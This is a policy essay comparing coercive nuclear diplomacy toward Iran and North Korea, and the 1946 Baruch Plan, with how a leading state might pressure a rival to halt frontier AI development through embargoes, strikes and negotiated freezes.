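In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. By the following spring American troops had occupied neighbouring Iraq, and Washington wanted the UN Security Council to take up Iran's case. Britain, France and Germany offered to keep the case out of the Council if Iran suspended enrichment, and Iran agreed in October 2003. From December 2003 to February 2006 Iran also voluntarily applied the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

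The two sides soon disagreed about what the suspension covered. Iran went on making centrifuge parts, and the arrangement broke down in mid-2004. A second agreement that November listed the suspended activities in more detail, and this time Iran complied for about nine months. But the text called the suspension voluntary, and Iran had promised to maintain it only while the parties negotiated a permanent agreement.

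Those negotiations failed over enrichment. The Europeans wanted guarantees that the programme was peaceful, and concluded that only a permanent end to enrichment would be adequate. In March 2005 Iran proposed to keep a limited programme under inspection, starting with about 3,000 centrifuges and expanding later. The Europeans refused, and the United States opposed any enrichment at all. In August the Europeans offered trade and a supply of reactor fuel in return for a binding commitment to give up enrichment, which the parties would review after ten years. Iran rejected the offer, resumed preparing uranium for enrichment that month, and restarted work at Natanz early in 2006.

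Iran seems to have made a bigger concession in secret. BuzzFeed News' *A Timeline of How We Got to an Iran Nuclear Deal* notes that American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. They thought international scrutiny and pressure was the main cause, though the IAEA later found that some work continued until 2009. Iran had never admitted to having a weapons programme, so it could end one without visibly giving in. Natanz was harder to give up because it was public and a matter of national pride.

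### Sanctions and sabotage, 2006–2012

The Security Council took up the case in 2006. In July it gave Iran a month to suspend enrichment, and in December it imposed the first sanctions. It promised to suspend them for as long as Iran stopped enriching, so the demand specified a clear action, a deadline, a penalty and a way to end the penalty. But the penalties were light, because Russia and China would not agree to anything that seriously hurt Iran's economy. They mainly covered nuclear and missile trade and the assets of people and companies in the programme. The United States, which had joined the Europeans in offering inducements, refused to negotiate until Iran suspended enrichment. Iran continued enriching, and by late 2007 it had about 3,000 centrifuges at Natanz, the number it had proposed as a first step two years earlier.

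Sabotage did more immediate damage. The Stuxnet virus, part of an American operation code-named Olympic Games, probably disabled about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. Iran replaced them, and its total output of enriched uranium kept rising. Between 2010 and 2012 assassins killed four Iranian nuclear scientists, and Iran blamed Israel. Neither the sabotage nor the killings came with an offer to stop if Iran complied, and Iran made no concession in response. In 2010 it began enriching uranium to nearly 20 per cent, which it said it needed to fuel a research reactor.

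The 2012 sanctions were much more painful. The United States threatened to shut foreign banks out of its financial system if they handled payments for Iranian oil, and the European Union stopped buying the oil in July. Iran's oil exports fell by more than half. But over roughly two years Iran doubled the number of centrifuges it had installed. Judged only by that number, the sanctions would have looked like a failure until just before Iran signed an agreement.

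### The cap of 2015

The Obama administration moved away from demanding zero enrichment. At a secret meeting in Oman in March 2013, American diplomats told their Iranian counterparts that the United States would consider a small enrichment programme as part of a wider settlement. In June Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had negotiated the suspensions of 2003 and 2004 and had campaigned on easing the country's isolation. The Iran Primer's *Iran Nuke Program 4* records that Obama telephoned Rouhani on 27 September, the first direct contact between American and Iranian presidents since the 1979 revolution.

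An interim deal followed in November. Iran stopped enriching above 5 per cent, agreed to dilute or convert its 20 per cent uranium, and installed no more centrifuges. In return it received about $7 billion in relief over six months, including some of its own frozen oil money. The main oil and banking sanctions stayed in place, so each side kept most of its leverage while they negotiated. The deal also provided for a "mutually defined" enrichment programme in any final agreement. This settled whether Iran could enrich at all, the question on which its talks with the Europeans had failed in 2005.

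Iran and six world powers reached the final deal on 14 July 2015. It exchanged limits and monitoring for relief from nuclear sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of Nuclear Diplomacy With Iran, 1967-2023* (2023). Iran could run 5,060 centrifuges for ten years. For fifteen years it could not enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent or keep more than 300 kg of enriched uranium gas, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. Inspectors could visit the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow daily on request. Iran sent about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and dismantled two-thirds of its centrifuges before the main sanctions were lifted in January 2016.

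The Security Council had demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment, but the six powers settled for much less. They got no limits on Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad, and the main nuclear limits would expire. Critics, including Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, argued that Iran could wait for them to expire and then legally build a much larger programme. Supporters replied that the deal increased the minimum time Iran would need to produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb from a few months to about a year, and that inspectors would detect any attempt to do so.

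### What made Iran agree

Many supporters of sanctions credit them with forcing the deal. Iran offered cuts this deep only after it lost half its oil exports, and Rouhani's voters wanted the economy to recover. Miller, too, attributes Iran's retreat to unexpectedly heavy penalties.

The other explanation is that the deal became possible when the United States dropped its demand for zero enrichment. Iran had proposed a limited programme in 2005, before the UN had imposed any sanctions. After ten years of pressure, the final agreement let Iran run more centrifuges than the 3,000 it had first asked for. The 2005 proposal was less restrictive than this comparison makes it look, because the 3,000 were meant to be the start of a much larger plant and inspections would probably have been weaker. The comparison still suggests that Iran objected more to giving up enrichment than to accepting limits.

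Sorting the main episodes by the size of the demand and the weight of the sanctions makes it easier to compare the two explanations.

| Demand | Light or no sanctions | Oil and banking sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Zero enrichment | 2005–2011: Iran refused | 2018–2020 and 2025: Iran refused |
| Capped enrichment | 2005: Iran proposed it and the Europeans refused | 2013–2015: Iran accepted; 2021–2022: talks failed |

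Iran has never accepted zero enrichment as a lasting condition, however heavy the sanctions. It accepted lasting limits only when it was offered a cap on enrichment while under heavy sanctions. The record suggests that the sanctions of 2012 were not enough on their own, but it can't show whether they were necessary, because nobody tested a serious offer of a cap without heavy sanctions.

Both explanations could be right, as a simple model illustrates. Suppose unrestricted enrichment is worth 1 to Iran, a cap lets it keep a share s of that value, and sanctions impose a loss c for as long as it refuses. Iran will accept zero enrichment only if c > 1, but it will accept a cap if c > 1 − s. If s is 0.6, sanctions must impose a loss of more than 0.4 to secure a cap. Early sanctions that impose a loss of 0.2 are too weak for either demand. Later sanctions that impose a loss of 0.5 are enough for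 a cap, but only half of what zero enrichment would require. In this example, Iran agrees only when the heavier sanctions are combined with the smaller demand.

These invented numbers apply only if Iran trusts the promise of relief. If it instead expects the relief to last with probability t, it will accept the cap only when tc > 1 − s, which under the same sanctions requires t to be above 80 per cent. A coercer that breaks its promise would therefore have to increase the pressure to get the same deal again, or else ask for less.

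### From a cap back to zero, 2018–2024

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within its limits. Later that month Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced twelve demands, including that Iran end enrichment, stop developing nuclear-capable missiles, withdraw its forces from Syria and end its support for armed groups across the Middle East. Washington restored its oil and banking sanctions in a campaign it called "maximum pressure". Iran's oil exports soon fell further than they had under Obama.

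Iran kept to the limits for about a year, hoping that Europe would make up for some of its losses. From mid-2019 it applied gradually increasing pressure of its own by breaking the limits one at a time. It usually announced each step in advance and said it would reverse course if it got sanctions relief. By November 2020 it had about twelve times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed.

In February 2021 Iran again stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and in April it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, days after sabotage at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. President Biden's administration tried to restore the nuclear deal in talks during 2021 and 2022. Iran wanted a guarantee that the United States would not withdraw again under a later president, which no American president could give. There were other disputes, but this one may explain why Iran refused roughly the terms it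 had accepted in 2015.

Iran's violations began and grew while maximum pressure was in full force, and Iran never came close to accepting Pompeo's list in those years. Defenders of the policy argue that Biden abandoned it too early. Iran's oil sales to China recovered during his term, and its enrichment to 60 per cent came after Trump had left office. Longer pressure might have produced a smaller agreement. By February 2025 almost 16,900 centrifuges were enriching uranium, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025). That was more than three times the number the deal allowed.

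### The deadline of 2025

In March 2025 Trump wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, proposing negotiations and reportedly setting a two-month deadline for a new deal. The letter was the closest thing to a classic ultimatum in the whole dispute, but Washington's demand remained unclear. Talks began on 12 April, according to The Iran Primer, with Oman mediating. In mid-April Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, suggested that Iran could enrich uranium to 3.67 per cent, then said a day later that it had to end enrichment. By May the administration was publicly insisting on zero enrichment.

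Iran's nuclear programme grew during the talks. Its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent reached 408.6 kg on 17 May, up 133.8 kg from the previous quarterly report, according to an IAEA report described by the EurAsian Times. Iran's total stock of enriched uranium was more than 45 times the 2015 limit. Iran may have been building leverage for the talks, but the growth also strengthened the case for attacking it.

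On 12 June the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Israel attacked the next morning, two days before another round of talks was due, and Trump pointed out that it was day 61, one day past his deadline. The United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and the fighting ended two days later. Trump had shown that missing his deadline had consequences, but also that Iran could be attacked while it was negotiating, which made any later invitation to talk less reassuring.

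Iran first hid what it could. On the day of the first attacks its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told the IAEA that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". The IAEA replied that Iran still had to declare any transfer. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Inspectors returned to a few undamaged sites that year, but to none of the seven damaged facilities that had held nuclear material.

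Britain, France and Germany had one threat left from the 2015 deal, a procedure for restoring the old UN sanctions that Russia and China could not veto. They started it in August and offered to delay the sanctions' return if Iran let inspectors back, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran signed an agreement on inspections with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September. The Europeans did not think this was enough, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. In November the IAEA's board passed a critical resolution, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iran had taken no steps to implement the agreement.

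The threat of UN sanctions led Iran to promise inspections, but Iran abandoned that promise after the Europeans carried out the threat. It is hard to say whether waiting would have helped, because Iran might have been stalling. The restored resolutions again require Iran to suspend all enrichment, a demand the Security Council first made in 2006, though Russia, China and Iran deny that the resolutions are back in force.

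### War and blockade in 2026

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. Two days after the second meeting the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Khamenei. Iran fired on Israel and the Gulf states and closed most of the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. The two sides reached a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum in June that was meant to lead to nuclear negotiations. The memorandum soon collapsed. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) attributes the collapse to conflicting positions on the strait. Iran is still obstructing the strait, and the US Navy is blockading Iranian ports.

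The two countries are now trying to compel each other. The United States is using Iran's trade as leverage to get nuclear concessions, and Iran is using the world's oil supply as leverage to end the blockade. Iran can't easily strike American territory, but its missiles and drones can reach the Gulf states, whose governments have urged Trump not to resume bombing. A country leading in AI could face the same problem if its rival retaliated against the allies that make its chips or chipmaking equipment.

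The negotiators are stuck on the order of concessions, according to sources on several sides in Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026), a Reuters analysis from 17 November. Iran wants Washington to lift the blockade, release frozen Iranian money and allow Iranian oil sales before serious talks begin. Iran would then reopen the strait and promise to discuss its nuclear programme later. Washington wants simultaneous steps, with verifiable nuclear commitments from the start. In September, negotiators in New York had explored a phased deal to reopen the strait and end the blockade. According to MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026), neither side wanted to give up its leverage first.

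Each side wants the other to act first, to protect itself from what the other might do next. If the United States lifted the blockade first, it would have less to offer for the uranium. If Iran gave up the uranium first, it would have little left to prevent another attack or get the sanctions lifted. Araghchi, quoted in Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*, said that fighting had resumed 15 days after the June agreement and asked what use another deal would be if war followed two months later. Trump, in turn, complains that Iran makes a deal and breaks it the next day.

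The American demand now goes beyond the one Iran refused before the war. Washington reportedly wants written guarantees that Iran will eliminate its enriched uranium and never resume enrichment. Iran says it will discuss the 60 per cent uranium but will not send it abroad. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported on 11 November that Mohsen Rezaei, the head of the Supreme National Security Council, had repeated this. That position leaves some room for compromise, since Iran could dilute the uranium at home under inspection. But Araghchi also wants an overall agreement that allows some enrichment, and nobody has reported an American offer to accept a cap on enrichment.

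It is also unclear whether Washington still wants a deal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told other foreign ministers in November that economic pressure would continue until Iran made concessions. On 12 November Trump said the United States didn't need an agreement, because "we've got their money" and their strait. Nine days later he told Fox News he wanted a permanent agreement. Xinhua's *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran* (2026) reports that on 1 December he again ruled out an agreement "in any way, shape, or form". But three days later Vice President JD Vance met Qatari and Emirati officials to coordinate their messages to Tehran.

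Trump may be bluffing to get better terms. But if Iran believes no concession will end the blockade, the blockade works like a chip embargo with no condition attached.

Iran's government may not be able to accept a deal either. European officials and analysts told Reuters that hardliners in the Revolutionary Guards think they have won, and that politicians had seen the speaker of parliament suffer for his part in the earlier agreement. "Everyone is scared of being the softest hardliner," said Alan Eyre, a former American negotiator. A senior American official said instead that economic pressure is devastating Iran and makes further fighting unnecessary. Eyre doesn't think Iran can last under the blockade, but he expects it to escalate before it gives in.

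### What force destroyed and what it compelled

The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) concluded that the attacks of June 2025 destroyed or disabled all of Iran's almost 22,000 installed centrifuges, along with its ability to make more and to produce the uranium gas that centrifuges need. The fighting in 2026 damaged the entrances to the main plant at Natanz and severely damaged a factory that made heavy water for reactors. Iran says it has stopped enriching, but it attributes the halt to the damage and has not agreed to keep it in place. This destruction has brought Washington closer to zero enrichment than at any time since 2006.

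Most of Iran's highly enriched uranium probably survived the attacks. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported in February 2026 that the IAEA and Western governments believed most of it was intact. Just before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 per cent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. If Iran enriched the whole stock further, it would be enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's measure.

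Nobody outside Iran can now confirm where its highly enriched uranium is. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) describes satellite images of regular traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran is thought to keep it. European and other Western officials told Reuters that a significant part was probably under Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified site near Natanz. The IAEA is also worried about a fourth enrichment plant, somewhere in the Isfahan complex. Iran declared the plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day Israel attacked. They have still not seen it, and a year later the agency did not know its exact location.

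Before the attacks of June 2025, IAEA inspectors were at Iranian nuclear sites almost every day. They have seen very little since, and in the first half of 2026 they reached only the Bushehr power station. Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of attack, and says its enemies have used inspections as cover for military strikes. An American offer of $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work has deepened its suspicion. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that military action has twice followed IAEA findings in the past 18 months. This gives Iran an argument for keeping inspectors out, though it doesn't show that they helped plan the attacks.

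Iran's handling of its uranium stock shows the clearest contrast between force and bargaining. Under the 2015 deal, it shipped out 11 tonnes in exchange for sanctions relief and the right to continue enriching. After two bombing campaigns and months of blockade, it refuses to ship out its 60 per cent enriched uranium, which weighs less than half a tonne. Part of the explanation is that this uranium is far closer to bomb material than the earlier stock, and that Iran has fewer other assets left. The attacks also made the uranium more valuable to Iran as a deterrent and a bargaining chip by destroying the centrifuges.

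Defenders of the attacks can reply that the alternative was worse. In the months before them, Iran was adding about 40 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent each month. At that rate it would have made roughly another 700 kg by November 2026, enough for about 16 more bombs, and the attacks almost certainly prevented most of that. Whether this justified them depends on what else was possible in June 2025. If Iran would have accepted a cap, Washington could have stopped the growth and kept the inspectors. If Iran was only stalling, attacking may have been the only way to slow its programme. A senior European official told Reuters that the 2026 war had "worsened the nuclear problem rather than solving it", while Trump says he would do it again.

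In AI, the rival's data centres correspond to the centrifuges and its trained models to the 440.9 kg of uranium. An attack on the data centres would probably also drive out any inspectors, so the leading state would have to guess what the rival was doing with the models it already had.

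## How a target pushes back: North Korea

North Korea, unlike Iran, has built nuclear weapons, although the United States began pressing it to stop in the early 1990s. It resisted by threatening harm in return, trading reversible pauses for concessions, moving work out of sight, relying on stronger allies and hurrying to finish a bomb.

North Korea's nuclear programme began at Yongbyon, a research complex north of Pyongyang, where a small reactor started up in 1986. Such a reactor creates plutonium in its fuel, and a reprocessing plant can separate it for use in a bomb. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but admitted inspectors only in 1992. According to the political scientist Tristan Volpe's *Proliferation Persuasion* (2015), it declared about 90 grams of plutonium from a single round of reprocessing in 1990. Inspectors' samples pointed to four rounds between 1989 and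 1992, so North Korea might have been hiding enough plutonium for a bomb.

### Seoul within range

When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea responded with its own ultimatum, announcing on 12 March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 90 days. Washington opened talks in June, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal. It also left the IAEA's cameras and seals in place at Yongbyon. Volpe thinks leaving them there helped North Korea bargain, because the Americans could see that it was moving towards making plutonium but had not yet done so.

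The talks stalled, and in May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor's fuel without inspectors present. It worked twice as fast as the inspectors had expected, and in a way that destroyed the evidence of past production. The fuel contained enough plutonium for about five bombs, and North Korea could start separating that plutonium within three to six months.

President Clinton considered bombing the reprocessing plant, the whole of Yongbyon, or Yongbyon together with North Korea's leadership and armed forces. Bombing only the plant would have missed any plutonium that North Korea had already moved. Any of the three attacks might have started a war, and North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, about 50 km from the border. General Gary Luck, who commanded American forces in Korea, told Clinton that the largest attack could succeed but would cause a million casualties and a trillion dollars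 in damage to South Korea.

Clinton backed away from a strike but kept preparing sanctions and sent more forces to the region, even though North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. The threat to Seoul therefore seems to have deterred an attack on Yongbyon more than it deterred economic pressure. Luck's estimate was for a full war, and nobody knows how much damage the artillery alone would have done. But North Korea did not need a nuclear weapon, or any means of reaching American territory, to make an attack look too dangerous.

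### Bargaining with an unfinished bomb

Former US president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June 1994 and found North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, willing to freeze the nuclear programme. Kim died in July, but the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Agreed Framework Text* (2021), North Korea would freeze its reactors and related plants within a month, under IAEA monitoring, but would finish dismantling them only when it had two new power reactors of a less dangerous type.

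Volpe (2018) argues in *Threatening Proliferation* that an unfinished nuclear programme gives a state bargaining power. A state that can make bomb material can threaten to go further and offer to stop in return for concessions. As it gets closer to a bomb, other states fear its threat more but trust its promise to stop less. The best time to bargain, which Volpe calls the "Goldilocks zone", begins when a state first becomes able to enrich uranium or separate plutonium.

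An invented example shows why the concessions worth offering North Korea might rise and then fall as its nuclear programme advances. If a North Korean bomb would do the United States 1 unit of harm, Washington should make concessions worth at most the amount by which a deal lowers the probability of a bomb. Early in the programme, a deal might lower that probability from 20 to 5 per cent, which is worth 0.15. Once North Korea can make plutonium, a deal might lower it from 70 to 30 per cent, which is worth 0.4. When the bomb is nearly finished, a deal might lower it only from 95 to 80 per cent, which is again worth 0.15.

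North Korea also badly needed a new source of aid. The Soviet Union had supplied most of the country's energy imports at a discount until the end of the Cold War. Volpe thinks Pyongyang wanted American aid to keep its elite and army loyal, and time to improve its missiles and learn to enrich uranium.

The theory has some support beyond North Korea. American allies used the same tactic, as Japan did in the 1960s to help recover Okinawa. But it is hard to judge how threatening a programme was without being influenced by the outcome of the bargaining. Iran is also a difficult case for the theory, because it got its best deal when it was only two or three months from having material for a bomb. Volpe answers that an advanced programme can still win concessions if its owner makes heavy sacrifices at the start, but that exception makes the theory harder to disprove.

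Volpe also describes how pressure can turn a target's programme into a bargaining asset. North Korea learned how much its plutonium mattered partly from Washington's alarm. A rival would likewise learn from an AI ultimatum how much the leading state might offer for a halt.

### What each side delivered

The freeze covered the working reactor, the reprocessing plant and an unfinished 50-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon, as well as an unfinished 200-megawatt reactor at Taechon, according to KEDO, the international consortium that was to build the new reactors. The United States promised fuel oil, trade and diplomatic ties, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear security.

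| Party | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Freeze the reactors and the reprocessing plant | It did so until December 2002 |
| North Korea | Store the used fuel safely and later give it up | Technicians sealed about 8,000 fuel rods in cans, but the rods never left Yongbyon |
| North Korea | Account for its past plutonium and dismantle the plants | The deal collapsed before these steps fell due |
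| United States | Supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year | The oil came, often late, until late 2002 |
| United States | Arrange two new reactors, with a target date of 2003 | Builders poured the first concrete in August 2002 and finished neither |
| United States | Reduce trade barriers | Washington eased some sanctions in 2000 |
| Both | Open liaison offices | Neither side opened one |
| United States | Give formal assurances against nuclear attack | It gave general assurances, but a Pentagon review leaked in 2002 named North Korea as a possible nuclear target |

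In the late 1990s North Korea began acquiring centrifuge technology from A. Q. Khan's network. Centrifuges are easier to hide than a reactor, which gives off a lot of heat. In October 2002 an American envoy, James Kelly, confronted North Korean officials about uranium enrichment. The Americans said the officials admitted to it, but Pyongyang later denied this.

KEDO stopped the oil deliveries in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and began separating the plutonium in the 8,000 rods.

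### Whether the freeze failed

Critics say North Korea took the oil while cheating on the deal. In 1997 Victor Gilinsky, a former American nuclear regulator, warned that the deal left North Korea's plants intact, so it could threaten to restart them, as it later did. Volpe adds that the deal did not cover missiles or bomb design, and that the oil would become less valuable to North Korea as its economy stabilised or it found other suppliers.

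Defenders of the freeze reply that North Korea separated no plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years. By American estimates, the two unfinished reactors could together have produced enough plutonium for about 30 bombs a year. They decayed during the freeze and North Korea never completed them, so the freeze did some permanent good even though it looked reversible. Uranium enrichment was much less advanced in 2002. North Korea first showed foreigners a centrifuge plant in 2010, although it may have had others earlier.

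Both sides contributed to the collapse of the 1994 Agreed Framework. The Republicans who won control of Congress weeks after the signing disliked the deal, and the reactors promised to North Korea ran years late. These problems may have made North Korea less willing to rely on American promises. But North Korea began seeking centrifuges before President George W. Bush took office, so his hostility can't explain why it cheated.

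The record supports the defenders' account of what the freeze achieved, but also the critics' view of North Korea's intentions. The weakest American decision was to stop the oil shipments without a way to preserve the freeze. Officials did not want to keep supplying oil to a government that was cheating, and some, including John Bolton, had wanted to end the agreement anyway. Washington was trying to stop an enrichment programme that was probably years from producing a bomb, but in doing so it lost control of plutonium that North Korea could use within months.

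### "Action for action"

China then hosted talks with the two Koreas, the United States, Japan and Russia. In a Joint Statement of 19 September 2005, North Korea committed to abandoning all its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes. The others offered energy aid and agreed to discuss a new reactor "at an appropriate time". The parties would proceed by "commitment for commitment, action for action", with each side taking a step as the other did.

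The statement did not specify which of one side's steps corresponded to which of the other's, or when they were due. The next day North Korea said it would not disarm until it had the reactor, while the United States wanted disarmament first. Days before the signing, the US Treasury had accused a bank in Macau of laundering North Korean money, and Macau's authorities froze about $25 million. Washington called this law enforcement, separate from the talks. Pyongyang saw it as a new punishment and boycotted the talks.

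North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. The explosion was small and brought UN sanctions, but within four months the United States agreed to a deal that included oil and a way to return the frozen money. North Korea shut down Yongbyon in July 2007 and blew up its cooling tower the following June. The process broke down in December 2008 over how inspectors would verify North Korea's declaration of its nuclear work, and a second test followed in May 2009.

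Small matching steps limit what either side loses if the other cheats. But each step gives them something new to argue about, and North Korea left the hardest steps, giving up its bombs and opening undeclared sites, until last. Volpe treats these years as evidence of diminishing returns, because North Korea now had a more frightening threat but would offer only a weak promise. But the American president had also changed, and Bush demanded more than Clinton had, so North Korea might have got less even if its programme had not advanced.

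### Finishing the weapon

In July 2017 Kim Jong Un, Kim Il Sung's grandson, tested two missiles that might reach the American mainland. President Trump threatened "fire and fury", and North Korea announced a plan to fire missiles into the sea near Guam, an American island with large military bases. On 3 September North Korea exploded its most powerful nuclear device so far. The Security Council restricted the country's exports and oil supplies, with China and Russia voting in favour. After testing a still larger missile in November, Kim declared his nuclear force complete.

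Kim turned to diplomacy weeks later. Supporters of the American policy credit the threats and sanctions, but Kim had also just obtained the weapon he wanted and could negotiate from a safer position. The threats did not stop him from finishing it. It is uncertain whether they made him hurry, because he had been testing missiles at a fast pace since before Trump took office.

Trump and Kim met in Singapore in June 2018. Kim promised to "work toward complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula", without defining the term or setting a date, and Trump suspended large military exercises with South Korea. In Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon if the Security Council lifted the main economic sanctions it had imposed since 2016. Trump wanted more, including an end to enrichment work that American intelligence had found elsewhere, and they parted without a deal.

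North Korea's hidden work had given it insurance, but it also weakened Yongbyon as a bargaining chip, because the United States had less reason to make concessions for closing one plant when it knew about others. Kim would also have kept his warheads and missiles under the deal he offered in Hanoi. However, refusing the offer left Yongbyon running. Experts cited in Outlook India's *Kim Jong Un Shows His Nuclear Warheads* estimate that North Korea can now make enough material for 12 to 15 bombs a year, compared with about six during Trump's first term. The Hanoi deal would have prevented only part of that growth, because North Korea also enriches uranium at Kangson, near Pyongyang.

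The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated in 2019 that North Korea had 20 to 30 warheads. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, put the number at around 60, with enough material for at least 90. Other estimates are higher. In August 2026 South Korea's defence minister gave a range of 80 to 120 but warned that nobody had officially verified it (Israel National News, *Kim Jong Un vows to expand nuclear capabilities, rejects denuclearization*). Jung (2025), in *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads*, cites a South Korean think tank's estimate of 150.

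Pyongyang now says it will not trade away its nuclear arsenal. On 26 November 2026 state media reported that Kim had called for more tactical nuclear weapons and would regard any challenge to his country's nuclear status as "an open declaration of war", according to Anews' *North Korea's Kim calls for further expansion of nuclear programme* (2026). He had recently ignored Trump's offer to meet. ABP Live's *North Korea Quietly Ramps Up Nuclear Program As Kim Rejects Denuclearisation* (2026) reports that he will talk only if Washington recognises North Korea as a nuclear state.

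This may still be a bargaining position. Lim Eul-chul, a South Korean professor quoted in Head Topics' *North Korea's Kim Kim Jong Un Calls for Wider Tactical Nuclear Weapons*, thinks Kim is raising his terms rather than ruling out talks for good. If so, North Korea might again accept limits on its programme in return for concessions, without giving the programme up.

### The use of protectors

Kim can wait partly because he has powerful allies. His grandfather, Kim Il Sung, signed defence treaties with both the Soviet Union and China in 1961 and learned to play them off against each other. Volpe notes that Moscow rejected Kim Il Sung's request for free military aid in 1962, but was eager to grant a larger one after it fell out with Beijing. When Soviet support disappeared, North Korea began offering the Americans restraint in return for benefits.

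Russia has since returned as a patron. North Korea sent troops and weapons for the war in Ukraine. In 2024 the two countries signed a mutual defence treaty, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026) quotes the American commander in South Korea as saying that Russia is sharing space, nuclear and missile-related technology in return. Such help makes sanctions less painful and the offer to lift them less attractive.

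A great power given an AI ultimatum would probably have no such protector. It might still be able to buy chips or rent computing power abroad, as Chinese companies already do.

### Which answers an AI rival would have

The best-supported defensive use of nuclear weapons is deterring attack. North Korea deterred a strike in 1994 with only a conventional threat to Seoul, but that threat did not stop Clinton from preparing sanctions. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China had about 620 nuclear warheads in January 2026 and expect the number to keep growing. This arsenal would likewise do much less to deter a chip embargo than an attack.

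China could answer an embargo by restricting exports of critical minerals, as it has done before. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets. In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven of them, and some carmakers soon had to stop production. The United States later lifted curbs on chip-design software as part of a truce. After China announced much wider mineral controls that October, both countries suspended some of their restrictions for a year. This is good evidence that China can win relief from technology restrictions, although the main American controls on AI chips remained. China's leverage will shrink as other countries open their own mines and refineries.

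Publishing model weights, as many Chinese companies do, would protect the rival's existing models from any attack on its data centres. But the companies apparently publish for commercial reasons, and nobody has shown that publishing helps a government resist coercion. Publishing would also give the leader a copy of the models and would not help the rival train the next system.

A rival could disperse its computing for the same purpose that North Korea hid its centrifuges, but the public evidence for this is weaker. In 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters using computers on three continents. The training took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 6 per cent of the lowest limit in the proposals for an AI halt. That estimate follows the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each of the trillion pieces of text used. Larger dispersed runs may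 be possible now, but slow connections between sites remain a handicap, and the rival would still need the chips.

The rival could also offer a partial freeze in exchange for concessions, such as pausing its largest training runs while keeping its chips and staff. No government has tried this with AI. In Volpe's terms, a country that already had advanced models would be bargaining late, because it could restart quickly and the leading state would have trouble believing its promise. But the Agreed Framework suggests that even a limited pause can be worth concessions if it holds back the most productive part of a programme.

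Racing to finish is the response with the least evidence behind it. North Korea could prove it had a bomb by exploding one. AI has no equivalent test, so a rival might build a very powerful system and still be unable to convince the leading state that attacking had become too dangerous. If the rival demonstrated the system, the leading state might attack before the rival could do more with it.

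## Who gives up what first: the Baruch Plan of 1946

Washington and Pyongyang argued for years about who should act first, and Washington and Tehran still do. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, had a similar argument with the Soviet Union after offering to give up its bombs if no other country built any. Among the nuclear cases, this is the closest to a technological leader asking its main rival to stop.

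### An authority to do the dangerous work

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to work out an American policy on the international control of atomic energy. The committee recruited a board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of a government power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the board's leading scientist. Their plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, came out in March.

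The consultants thought inspection alone would fail because nuclear power and bombs require most of the same steps, a problem that later arose in Iran. Inspectors watching a national nuclear industry would have to guess what the government meant to do with material it was entitled to have. The consultants therefore proposed that an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Countries could still operate power stations and research reactors, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" to make it useless for weapons.

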